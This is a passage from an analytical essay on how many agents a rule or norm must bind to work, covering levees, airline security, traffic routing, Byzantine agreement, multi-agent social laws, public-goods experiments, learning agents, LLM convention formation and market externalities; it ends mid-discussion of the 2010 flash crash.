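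Suppose the ten farms lie behind a levee, and each farmer maintains his own stretch for $3,500 a year. A sound levee is worth $10,000 to each farm, and a levee with a gap is worth nothing, so the rule must now bind all ten. But a farmer hardly needs to be forced if the other nine stretches are sound, because he then pays $3,500 and gets $10,000. This is an assurance game, and he should do his part if he thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that all the others will do theirs. If they act independently, each of them has to be about 89 per cent reliable for the chance to be that high. An inspector who published his findings might persuade everyone to comply without fining anybody.

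Now suppose the farms need a flood siren, which costs $3,500 and is worth $5,000 to each farm. One siren can be heard everywhere, so a rule that made all ten farmers buy one would waste $31,500. Binding one farmer is enough. Each farmer would buy a siren if he were sure that nobody else would, but he would much rather leave it to a neighbour.

Free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing, should therefore be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot ones. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, derived this prediction and reported strong support for it in experiments where players moved in turn. The number of agents a rule must bind is a poor guide to how much compulsion it needs. The levee rule must bind ten farmers but needs very little compulsion, while the aquifer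 rule can work with only four, who are always tempted to leave.

### Airlines that follow one another

An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked out when airlines in this position would pay for screening. In their example, which makes the danger far greater than it really is, screening costs 185 a trip and a bomb does 1,000 of damage. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of being bombed by a bag it accepted itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 0.1 chance of a bomb arriving by transfer. These are one airline's expected costs:

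| | The other airline screens | The other does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

The bottom right figure is 280 and not 300 because a plane can blow up only once, so the transferred bomb matters only in the 80 per cent of cases where the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane. Screening is also worth less when the other airline doesn't screen, because a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens if and only if the other does, which makes this another assurance game.

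Kunreuther and Heal extend the example to ten airlines, each equally likely to receive any transferred bag. If screening costs less than about 181, every airline will screen regardless of what the others do, and if it costs more than 200, none will. At costs between those figures, either all of them screen or none do.

The formula implies that an airline finds screening worthwhile at a cost of 185 once three others screen. A law that binds only three of the ten airlines will therefore lead the other seven to follow. After that, the government could repeal the law without any airline wanting to stop. If screening costs 195, the law must bind seven airlines before the last three will follow.

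The government could also bind all ten airlines lightly, by fining them 5 a trip for not screening. That would be enough to make each airline screen at a cost of 185, even if it expected none of the others to. Or an airline association could refuse transferred bags from any airline that didn't screen.

Computer networks resemble airlines, except that a virus can damage every machine it reaches. If the figures stay the same and each unprotected computer has a 0.1 chance of infecting each of the others, one unprotected machine among the other nine reduces the value of protecting yours from 200 to 180, less than the 185 it costs. The rule therefore has to bind nine owners before the tenth will follow it voluntarily, whereas it had to bind only three airlines. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the incentive to protect one more shrinks towards zero.

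In a more general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) define a *critical coalition* as a group whose decision to invest in security leads everyone else to invest too. They show that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest. Its members need not be the most prominent firms. By their account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, on an airline with minimal security, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

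Binding a few agents can lead the rest to follow in this way only when one agent's precautions make other people's more worthwhile. Heal and Kunreuther contrast this with vaccination. If a vaccine protects completely, I have less reason to get it when my neighbours have had it, because I am less likely to catch the disease from them. Requiring half a town to be vaccinated may therefore make the other half less willing to get the vaccine, much as a pumping limit may lead those it doesn't bind to pump more. Similarly, a firm that can learn from its rivals' discoveries has less need to make its own.

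### Two roads

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads that connect two towns. In the modern version of his example, the slow road always takes an hour, while the fast road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. If only a fifth of the drivers use the fast road, their trip takes 12 minutes. But since the fast road never takes longer than the slow one, drivers who think only of themselves all take it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

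If a share x takes the fast road, the average time is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest when x is a half. So a rule that sends half the drivers down the slow road cuts the average from 1 hour to 0.75 hours. The bound drivers still take an hour, and the others take half an hour.

The rule leaves the bound drivers no worse off, since they would have spent an hour on the fast road without it, but the other drivers get the entire benefit. Any bound driver who broke the rule would save almost 30 minutes. A fairer version would bind each driver on alternate days, with half the drivers bound each day. The traffic would be the same, and each driver would average 45 minutes. The two versions are equally efficient, but only the second is easy to justify to the people it binds.

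Binding too many drivers leaves the fast road underused. A rule that sends three-quarters of them down the slow road gives an average trip of about 0.81 hours, no better than binding a quarter of them. Binding everyone brings the average back to an hour.

Roughgarden (2002), in *Selfish Routing*, studied networks whose users are free to follow their own interests. He proved that a planner who directs a share α of the drivers on any number of parallel roads can keep the average travel time to at most 1/α times the best possible, provided no road gets faster as traffic increases. The planner does this by sending the bound drivers first to the roads that would be slowest in the best arrangement. If the planner directs half the drivers, the average will be at most twice the best possible.

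This guarantee covers the worst case, and the results on many roads are much better. In Pigou's example, the average travel time is a third above the best possible even when nobody is bound. The guarantee is more useful when congestion sets in suddenly. Suppose the fast road takes x¹⁰ hours, so traffic flows freely until the road is nearly full. Binding about 21 per cent of the drivers to the slow road then cuts the average travel time from an hour to about 17 minutes.

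The guarantee also depends on the layout of the roads. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* describes networks with a single origin and destination in which no way of directing the bound drivers achieves a comparable improvement. We can therefore conclude little from the share of drivers a rule binds unless we also know how the roads connect.

### Agents that may do anything

The outsiders in these examples pursue their own profit or save themselves time, which makes them fairly predictable. Engineers who build reliable computer systems have to allow for less predictable behavior, because a broken component may send contradictory messages to different parts of the system. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes this problem in terms of generals camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The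 loyal generals must all end up with the same plan, and if the general who gives the order is loyal, it must be the plan he ordered.

Three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that he was told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant must retreat by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

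Lamport and colleagues proved that, with spoken messages, the Byzantine generals problem has a solution if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so a group of ten can tolerate three. The bound agents here are the loyal generals, who follow the procedure. In a group of ten, any seven are enough, but with only six the procedure can fail.

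The result assumes that every message arrives as it was sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that silence is detectable. It also assumes that a general can misreport what another general said. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Ten farmers telephoning one another to choose a date to shut off their pumps would face the harder case, without signatures, because a liar could misreport what a neighbour proposed. If each farmer had to sign his proposal, a liar could no longer do this.

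All this guarantees only that the parties agree. The generals may still agree on a foolish plan, and the farmers on a date that is much too late. We also can't infer from the two-thirds threshold how many farms have to limit their pumping, because a farm that pumps freely can do damage without confusing anybody.

### Whose compliance is enough

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) consider robots that share a building but have different programmers. It would be impractical for one person to program all the robots, and negotiating whenever two of them met could take up most of their time. A "social law", such as keeping to the right of every path, would prevent head-on collisions without a single programmer or constant negotiation. Each programmer gives up some options and in return can count on how the other robots will behave.

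They tested the idea mathematically on a square grid. Under their first traffic law, every robot keeps moving along one winding route that passes through every point. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points a robot may have to take nearly 10,000 steps to reach the point next to it. Their second law creates one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and sets special rules for the areas between the lanes. The robots must be able to see their immediate neighbours, and the grid must be large relative to the number of robots. A trip that would take a lone robot 100 steps then takes at most about 300, plus some extra steps that matter less as the grid grows.

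Both results depend on every programmer obeying the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that this kind of theory had neglected whether a law is stable. When agents have different designers, some may find it irrational to obey.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) asked in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* what happens when some agents do not comply with a rule because a message was lost, they gain by cheating, or they are malicious, like a computer virus. They call a group of agents *sufficient* if the rule achieves its purpose whenever all of the group comply, whatever other agents do, and *necessary* if the rule cannot achieve its purpose unless all of the group comply.

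One example is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Ann needs the printer and a PC, Bob needs the printer and a scanner, Carol needs a scanner and a PC, and Dan needs only a scanner (the original uses letters instead of names). The rule is that anyone who has everything they need must give it all up at their next turn. It is meant to let each of them repeatedly get what they need.

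Ann and Bob must both comply, because otherwise either could keep the printer forever and the other would never get it. Their compliance alone is not enough, because Carol and Dan could each keep a scanner. If either Carol or Dan also complies, one scanner keeps circulating and everyone is served. So Ann and Bob are necessary, and the two of them together with either Carol or Dan are sufficient.

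Ågotnes and colleagues also define a rule's *resilience* as the largest number of agents that can ignore it, whoever they are, without defeating its purpose. Here the resilience is zero. Compliance by three of the four people can be enough, but not if the one who cheats is Ann. If Ann goes home, compliance by any two of the remaining three is enough, so the resilience rises to one. If all four had needed only a PC, the resilience would have been two.

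With three PCs, two scanners and one printer, the agents are unequal, so just counting how many are bound is misleading. The aquifer seemed to need limits on four farms, no matter which, only because all the farms were identical. If one farm had a pump as big as the other nine combined, a limit on that farm alone might achieve a great deal, and a limit that left it out might achieve very little.

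Ågotnes and colleagues prove that working out who is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is quick in every case. The problem is much easier if the rule is meant to ensure that something happens however events unfold, as in the conference example. It is then enough to check what happens when the proposed group complies and everyone else does as they like, because further compliance can only help.

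Having more agents comply with a norm can do harm when the purpose is to keep something possible. Suppose a town wants any resident to be able to reach the hospital within ten minutes, but the shortest route runs through a park where a rule forbids driving. Binding more drivers to the rule leaves fewer who can get there in time.

### Rules drawn too wide

Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that a stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goals. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for laws that constrain agents as little as possible while still letting them all achieve their goals. An agent under such a law can adapt more easily when its abilities or goals change. Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that putting a law into effect has a cost, which a designer has to weigh against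 what the law achieves. Each extra farm that holds back raises the ten farms' total by $6,500 a season. If metering a farm cost $7,000 a season, it would be better not to bind any of them.

Breaches may be one sign that a rule binds too many agents or asks too much of them. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that assesses the kind of disobedience before responding to a breach. It would sanction some kinds and also record them as a signal that the rule may need reform. It would sanction trolls too, but their breaches would not influence reform.

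Economists who study local government face a version of the same problem. *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization* gives the example of a community whose mosquito spraying also reduces bites in a neighbouring community that does not spray. If the first community considers only its own residents, it will probably spray too little. Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, argued that the people who benefit from a shared good should be the same people who pay for it. This requires a separate boundary for each good, and Olson thought a boundary could be too wide as well as too narrow.

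Suppose a small dam would refill the aquifer faster. It would cost $50,000 and be worth $6,500 to each of the ten farms, or $65,000 in total. Whoever is inside the boundary decides by majority vote whether to build it and shares the cost equally.

| Farms inside the boundary | Cost to each | Who gains | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the ten | $12,500 | Nobody inside | Against |
| All ten | $5,000 | All ten | For |
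| The ten and 40 others | $1,000 | The ten only | 40 to 10 against |

The dam is worth building in every case, but only the ten farms voting by themselves would build it. A majority can also approve a dam that costs more than it is worth. If the 40 others wanted one on a different river, they could make the ten help pay for it.

A pumping limit can also do harm by covering too many farms. If it includes five farms across the road that draw their water from a river, each of them loses $3,500 a season and the aquifer gains nothing. The ten farms still gain $65,000, so the rule looks like a success overall, with a net gain of $47,500. The $17,500 in losses, which benefit no one, would show up only if the two groups of farms were counted separately.

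Fitting the boundary to the aquifer also costs money, because a water district needs an office, a clerk and elections. The dam brings the ten farms a surplus of $15,000. If setting up the district cost $20,000 and it would only ever build the dam, the farms would do better to stay in the county and persuade the other 40 to vote for the dam, for instance by paying its whole cost themselves.

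## Controlled experiments with people and with software agents

The aquifer model assumes that four farms will cut their pumping for a small gain even though six outsiders gain eight times as much without cutting theirs. Real farmers might resent the outsiders too much to sign such an agreement. Experimenters can test this by setting the payoffs, letting people choose, and paying them according to the result.

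### Binding yourself while a neighbour stays free

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave 88 people in Amsterdam this kind of choice. The participants played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player got 20 points to keep or put into a shared pot. Each point in the pot gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. As on the aquifer, contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less.

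Before anyone gave, the players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put in all 20 points. Those who were willing learned how many of them there were and then voted, and the organisation went ahead only if all of them voted for it. It cost its members 2 points in total. Players outside it could give as much or as little as they liked. If they gave nothing, these were the payoffs:

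| Members | Each member earns (0.4 version) | Each outsider earns (0.4 version) | Each member earns (0.65 version) | Each outsider earns (0.65 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | none left | 51.5 | none left |

Everybody earns 20 if there is no organisation and nobody gives anything. An organisation therefore needs at least three members to make them better off in the 0.4 version, and at least two in the 0.65 version. These are also the self-enforcing sizes, by the same reasoning that led to four farms.

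The players mostly held out for more members than predicted. In the 0.4 version they founded 95 organisations in 220 rounds, of which 79 included all four players and only 15 had the predicted three. In the 0.65 version they founded 132, of which 90 included all four and 15 had the predicted two. In the 0.4 version, the organisation went ahead 23 per cent of the time when exactly three players were willing to join. When all four were willing, it went ahead 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds.

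Kosfeld and colleagues think players turned down the smaller organisations because they disliked the inequality. In both versions, a lone outsider earns 20.7 points more than each of the three members. A member in the 0.4 version gains only 3.3 points from going ahead, so he will refuse if each point of that gap bothers him as much as losing a sixth of a point himself. In the 0.65 version he gains 18.3 points, so the gap would have to bother him more than five times as much for him to refuse. Three-member organisations went ahead more often in that version, 37 per cent of the time.

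A selfish player might also have refused. The same four people met again in the next round, so three of them could give up 3.3 points each now in the hope of persuading the fourth to join. If the fourth joined, each of the three would gain 8.2 points in every later round. Mixing the players into new groups each round would have helped separate this motive from a dislike of inequality.

The unanimity rule also makes the players look more reluctant than they probably were. If three people decide independently and each has a 61 per cent chance of voting in favour, all three will do so only 23 per cent of the time. Most individual votes on three-member organisations may therefore have been in favour.

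Whatever the players' motives, their refusals made staying out less attractive. Suppose a player in the 0.4 version has three willing partners. If he stays out and they go ahead, he earns 44 points. But such partners went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, and groups without an organisation averaged about 22.5 points per player, so he can expect about 27.5 points if he stays out and about 28.7 if he joins. In the 0.65 version, the same calculation gives about 43 points for staying out and 50 for joining.

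A minimum-participation clause in a treaty works the same way, because the treaty binds nobody until a stated number have joined. If the ten farms' rule required all ten, a farm that stayed out would gain nothing, whereas joining would gain it $6,500. The tenth farmer might not believe that the other nine would give up $5,500 each to spite him. The players in Amsterdam had no such clause, but in the 0.4 version, groups with one holdout gave up the organisation about three times in four.

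On average, players who could found an organisation gave 10.6 points a round in the 0.4 version, against 5.0 for players who could not. In the 0.65 version the figures were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules gave members no choice about their contribution, so they could not cheat. In a further test with 52 people, members could cheat but faced a penalty if they did. They learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

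### People who give if others give

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured how much people's giving depends on what others give. They used the same payoffs as the 0.4 version above and asked 44 people to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount the other three might give. About half gave more as the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did, and most of the rest matched the others up to a point and then gave less.

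People in the first group are *conditional cooperators*, and a single person who gives nothing can reduce how much they give. Suppose three conditional cooperators each give 12 points, and in every later round each gives the average of what the other three players gave in the round before. If the fourth player never gives anything, the three will give 8 points in the next round, then 5.3, and 1.6 after five rounds. With nine conditional cooperators and one person who gives nothing, each of the nine will give 6.7 after five rounds. If a rule made that one person give 12 points too, the others would keep giving 12 without being forced to.

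In the Amsterdam groups that had the 0.4 payoffs and no chance to found an organisation, average giving fell similarly, from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth. This doesn't prove conditional cooperation was the cause, since selfish players who were slow to understand the game would also give less over time.

These results suggest that a rule mainly needs to restrain the roughly 30 per cent who never give, though it may have to bind everyone to reach them, as with Kavka's dominators. But the table showed each person exactly what the others would give, whereas a farmer has to guess what his neighbours will do. A conditional cooperator who underestimates their restraint will pump as much water as a selfish farmer.

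### Choosing a group that can punish

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people move between a group whose members could punish one another and a group whose members could not. The 84 participants played for 30 rounds in separate populations of twelve. In each round they chose a group and got 20 tokens to keep or contribute to it. Each member then received an equal share of 1.6 times the group's total contributions. Everyone then got 20 more tokens, and members of the punishing group could spend a token to take three from another member or give another member one.

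If everyone in a group gives everything, each earns 52 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 40. In a group of twelve where the other eleven give everything, someone who gives nothing gains 17.3 tokens. The others can cancel that gain by spending six tokens on punishing him. Punishing was optional, but about a fifth of those who gave a lot punished people who gave little.

At first, 63 per cent of people chose the group without punishment. Before the fifth round they averaged 42.6 tokens a round, while the punishing group averaged 36.7. After that round the punishing group averaged 47.1 and the other 41.4. By the end, 93 per cent of people were in the punishing group. In the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, Gürerk and colleagues write that the society without sanctions "becomes fully depopulated". That is a slight exaggeration, since six of the 84 people were still in it.

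In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 people in each of seven European cities. They used the original software and instructions, translated where necessary.

| | Chose the punishing group, first round | Chose it, last round | Last-round earnings with punishment | Last-round earnings without |
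|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five of the seven cities met all the tests that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the punishing group did not earn significantly more in the last round, and in Oxford over a third of people had stayed out of it. Unlike the original participants, who disliked punishment at first, more than half of the people in every city chose the punishing group from the start. In every city, however, people in the punishing group earned less in the first round than people in the other group, much like Gauthier's first few compliers.

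Lo Iacono and colleagues planned to include New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic prevented it, so the results may not hold outside Europe. They also point out that the original payoffs were fairly arbitrary, and that nobody knows how expensive punishment can become before people stop using it.

For the ten farms, a more serious limitation is that people in the group without punishment got nothing from what members of the punishing group gave. Kosfeld and colleagues make this criticism of several experiments in which people choose their own institutions. A farmer who keeps pumping, by contrast, benefits from his neighbours' restraint. The experiment therefore supports Hobbes's answer to the Foole only for groups that can exclude cheats.

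### Bystanders

Other experiments include bystanders, like the villagers beside the aquifer. In *We Are Not Alone*, Engel and Rockenbach (2009) studied groups whose contributions to a shared good could also affect bystanders. When people risked ending up worse off than the bystanders, they gave less, whether their giving helped or harmed the bystanders. People also gave less when bystanders were present but unaffected.

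Lister argued that someone who cannot contribute shows the others no disrespect. If these results are right, people may still hold back when such a person gets ahead of them. A simple dislike of falling behind would explain that, but fairness in Lister's sense would not. The players in Amsterdam could have turned down partial organisations for the same reason, without blaming the outsider.

The evidence is mixed, however. The abstract of another version of *We are not alone* reports that helping or harming bystanders had almost no effect unless the group had first formed a norm about how much to give. A later experiment, *Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014), fits that version better. Without a vote, people gave about the same whether outsiders gained, lost or were unaffected. When there was a vote on a recommended contribution, people gave more if outsiders were unaffected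 and less if giving would harm them.

The outsiders in that experiment were passive, so fear of retaliation does not explain why people spared them. Hume would probably have called their restraint humanity rather than justice. Discussing a common rule may have led people to think about who else it affected, which is mildly encouraging for the villagers. But the farmers would have much more at stake than players in a laboratory.

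### Four programs and a sovereign

Programs that learn by trial and error are useful for testing arguments about self-interest, because the programmer decides what they are rewarded for. In an undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tested Hobbes's remedy on four such programs. Each program kept a running estimate of each possible action's value and usually chose the action with the highest estimate. The programs moved around a grid of sixteen squares, claiming land as they went. Each turn, a program earned 1 point for every square it held, plus 10 if it invaded another's land, and lost 25 if another had invaded its own.

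Ordinary learners kept invading each other, with only brief improvements. Long then made three changes at once. Each program learned from the others' experience as well as its own. After every round of turns, the programs voted on whether to defer to a sovereign, and if at least three of the four voted to defer, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote. The sovereign gave all four a bonus when the vote succeeded and penalized those who had voted to defer when it failed. Invasions fell to about zero within 250,000 steps.

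This is weaker support for Hobbes than it seems. No program could invade after a successful vote, so the fall in invasions only shows that the programs learned to vote for the sovereign. They had a strong reason to, because the bonus in these runs was 15 points, more than the 10 they could get by invading. The ordinary learners could receive the bonus too, but Long did not let them learn from it. He ran each comparison three times. He did not test the three changes separately, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

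The vote of three programs always bound the fourth, so the experiment also leaves out the case that matters most here, in which one program is exempt. Exempting the fourth would have been an easy way to test whether the other three still voted to defer. In Long's version, the sovereign is part of the rules of the game, so it never makes a mistake or takes anybody's land. Long suggests making it a separate agent, which might punish badly.

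Long also had trained programs play each other to find out which game they were playing. In about ten of the 15 trials the payoffs formed an assurance game, and in the rest a program could gain by exploiting a peaceable one. In the trial whose payoffs he reports, two peaceable programs averaged 0.459 points a step and two invaders averaged 0.455. This difference of less than 1 per cent gives little reason to prefer one reading of Hobbes to another.

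### Newcomers who assume that there is a norm

The programs in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) work out an unwritten rule by watching others, whereas Long's had to vote for theirs. Their simulated world has an orchard and a river. They gain by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if the river gets dirty. The possible norms include a ban on taking apples from someone else's land, and a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

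A newcomer assumes that everyone else shares some set of norms, but does not know which. When it sees a program pass up a desirable apple, it becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking that apple. Suppose the newcomer initially gives such a norm a 5 per cent chance of existing. It expects others to pass up an apple on foreign land 95 per cent of the time if the norm exists, and half the time if it does not. Each time it sees a program do so, the odds that the norm exists nearly double. Its belief rises to about 57 per cent after five such observations and about 97 per cent after ten. Seeing one theft then lowers it to about 76 per cent.

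Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that newcomers learned norms from far less experience than programs that learn only from punishment. Norms survived as old programs left and new ones arrived. Programs that began with different beliefs about the norms could converge on one set, because each complied tentatively with what it thought the norms were and the others learned from watching it.

A newcomer that assumes everyone shares the norm would treat an outsider's thefts as evidence that there is no norm. With the figures above, and outsiders who take apples half the time, the newcomer will still come to believe in the norm if a tenth of the programs are outsiders. If more than about 37 per cent are, it will eventually conclude that there is no norm, even if most programs follow it. The share of programs that a norm covers can therefore affect whether anyone learns it, apart from what the outsiders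 take.

The newcomer could avoid this mistake if it could recognise outsiders and consider that a norm might not apply to them. Programs in this orchard have visible roles, and some norms apply only to one role. But they can also see everything every other program does, which newcomers to a real community cannot. The programs were also built to incur a penalty for breaking norms they believed in, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a norm is sure to be stable if that penalty is high enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents could learn a norm than of why a selfish agent would follow it.

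### Committed minorities

With language models, researchers could run such experiments on agents that had not been built to look for norms. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired copies of a model at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Both gained if they chose the same name and lost if they did not. Each copy remembered only its own last few rounds, yet populations settled on one name without central direction.

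The experimenters then added copies that always used a different name. A large enough group of these overturned the convention, but the size needed ranged from a few per cent of the population to well over half, depending on the model and the name. In a similar experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about a quarter was enough.

Simple arithmetic shows why there might be a threshold. Suppose everyone in a large population uses whichever name most of their last five partners used, except for a committed minority that always uses a new one. If the minority is 15 per cent of the population, an ordinary member occasionally meets three or more people using the new name and switches to it for a while, but use of the new name levels off at about a fifth of the population. If the minority is 20 per cent, each round of switching causes more,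 until everyone uses the new name. The threshold is about 17 per cent, and it falls to about 11 per cent if people remember only their last three partners, so small differences in how agents weigh experience can change it.

These committed agents are outsiders because the convention does not govern them, but they behave quite differently from a farmer who keeps pumping. Naming is a coordination problem, so nobody gains by using a different name from everyone else. The committed agents lose points in most of their early encounters, and they succeed only because they don't respond to the loss. A farmer who wants to profit from his neighbours' restraint does not want them to copy him. Ashery and colleagues found a wide range using models released in 2023 and 2024, so it is risky to assume any particular figure for later models.

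### From small groups to open systems

In both the human and the software experiments, an outsider can do damage through what others learn from him as well as through what he takes. A conditional cooperator who sees somebody give nothing gives less, and a newcomer to the orchard who sees a theft doubts the norm. Only the human participants rejected a rule that would have benefited them on the grounds that it didn't bind someone. Long's programs couldn't have done so because their votes bound everyone, and the other programs had no chance to refuse a rule.

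All of these groups were closed, so nobody could join uninvited or return under a new name. Gürerk's participants, however, could not follow anyone from one round to the next, because they saw what each person in their group had given in a shuffled order. They still punished people who gave little. An open system might therefore work without lasting identities if members can see what each agent has just done and punish it before it leaves.

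Punishment may even become easier in a larger group. With Gürerk's payoffs, seven tokens spent on punishment wipe out what a person gains by giving nothing, whatever the size of the group. If a fifth of the members are willing to punish, two or three people share those seven tokens in a group of twelve, and twenty share them in a group of a hundred. This works only if all twenty can see the offence and none of them leaves the punishment to the others. Lo Iacono and colleagues list the effect of larger populations as an open question.

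Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a group grows. In the last five rounds of the 0.4 version in Amsterdam, four willing players founded an organisation 94 per cent of the time. If they decided independently, each voted in favour about 98.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten people would all agree 86 per cent of the time and a hundred only 21 per cent, so a hundred people who accept a rule only if it binds everyone would usually end up with no rule.

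Members might be less strict about outsiders in a larger group, where one free rider takes less from each of them. In the model of inequality that Kosfeld and colleagues use, a member compares himself with everyone else on average, so one outsider among a hundred bothers him much less than one among four. Experiments with groups of four can't show whether this greater tolerance would make up for the difficulty of getting a hundred people to agree.

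## Markets and shared infrastructure: what has been observed

Share markets, petrol markets and the internet connect thousands or millions of agents, most of whom never meet. Nobody asks them all to agree to a rule before it takes effect. A regulator usually binds the agents it has power over and finds out later which outsiders matter. It can then bind more agents, admit outsiders only if they comply, or cut them off.

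### Four ways to affect a stranger

Strangers can affect one another through congestion, as when each extra driver on Pigou's fast road slows the others. They can also change prices for one another. A hospital that orders a million masks raises the price of masks for a dentist it has no dealings with.

Harm can also spread by contagion from one agent to the next. An airline may load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. An investor whose shares fall may have to sell other shares to repay a loan, and those shares then fall too.

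Strangers may also depend on a common supplier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. A rule about how CrowdStrike tested its updates might have protected all these organisations, though it would have bound only one company. A rule about how the organisations treated one another would not have helped, because the fault did not spread between them.

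### Does a price change count?

Kant wanted a common law for all people who can influence one another. If influence through prices counts, that law would cover nearly everyone, because anyone who buys bread makes it very slightly more expensive for everyone else. Economists distinguish *technological* externalities, which affect people directly, as smoke does, from *pecuniary* externalities, which affect them only through prices.

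The standard view is that pecuniary externalities need no rule if markets are competitive and complete. A market is competitive when nobody is big enough to set the price, and markets are complete when people can trade or insure everything that matters to them. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explain this reasoning in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* and argue that it rarely applies.

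Suppose a farmer plants more onions, and the price of a sack falls from $20 to $19.90. A neighbour who sells 2,000 sacks loses $200, but her customers save the same amount. If ten of her sacks cost between $19.90 and $20 each to grow, she will stop growing them and avoid losing about 5 cents on each, or 50 cents in total. This saving is small because she had already expanded until the last sack barely paid for itself.

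The neighbour may still go bankrupt if prices keep falling. The argument shows only that a rule against planting onions could not make everyone better off. This is weaker than showing that she has no complaint against the farmer who undersells her, and Nozick needed a separate premise about rights to reach that conclusion.

Greenwald and Stiglitz object that the gains and losses stop cancelling out when people lack information or cannot insure themselves. One of their examples is a market where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers know only the average. Suppose half of all used pumps are good. Owners want at least $900 for a good pump and $400 for a bad one, while buyers value them at $1,200 and $500. Since buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay at most $850. No owner of a good pump will sell at that price, so only bad pumps change hands.

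A subsidy of $50 a sale would raise what sellers receive to $900, just enough to bring the good pumps onto the market. Each good pump is worth $300 more to its buyer than to its owner, so selling it creates a gain of $300. The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to sellers. In this market, a change in price also changes which pumps are for sale, and therefore the quality every buyer can expect.

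Greenwald and Stiglitz say that information is imperfect and markets are incomplete in practically all economies, so some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had already made a related claim in the title of *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. But such a tax or subsidy may exist without anyone being able to identify it. Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside the politics of choosing one, and a government that cannot tell good pumps from bad may also misjudge the subsidy.

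A price change affects people, but that alone does not justify binding whoever caused it. The case for a rule is stronger if some sellers have the power to set prices, buyers know too little, or the price change leads someone to cause direct harm elsewhere.

### One exchange slows down

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described the crash twelve days later in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. About 86 per cent of securities never fell 10 per cent below their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14 per cent fell further than the market as a whole, and some traded for a penny.

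Many US exchanges trade the same shares. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in that share to give more buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges kept trading normally, so traders who did not want to wait could send their orders there. Some market participants thought this made the crash worse.

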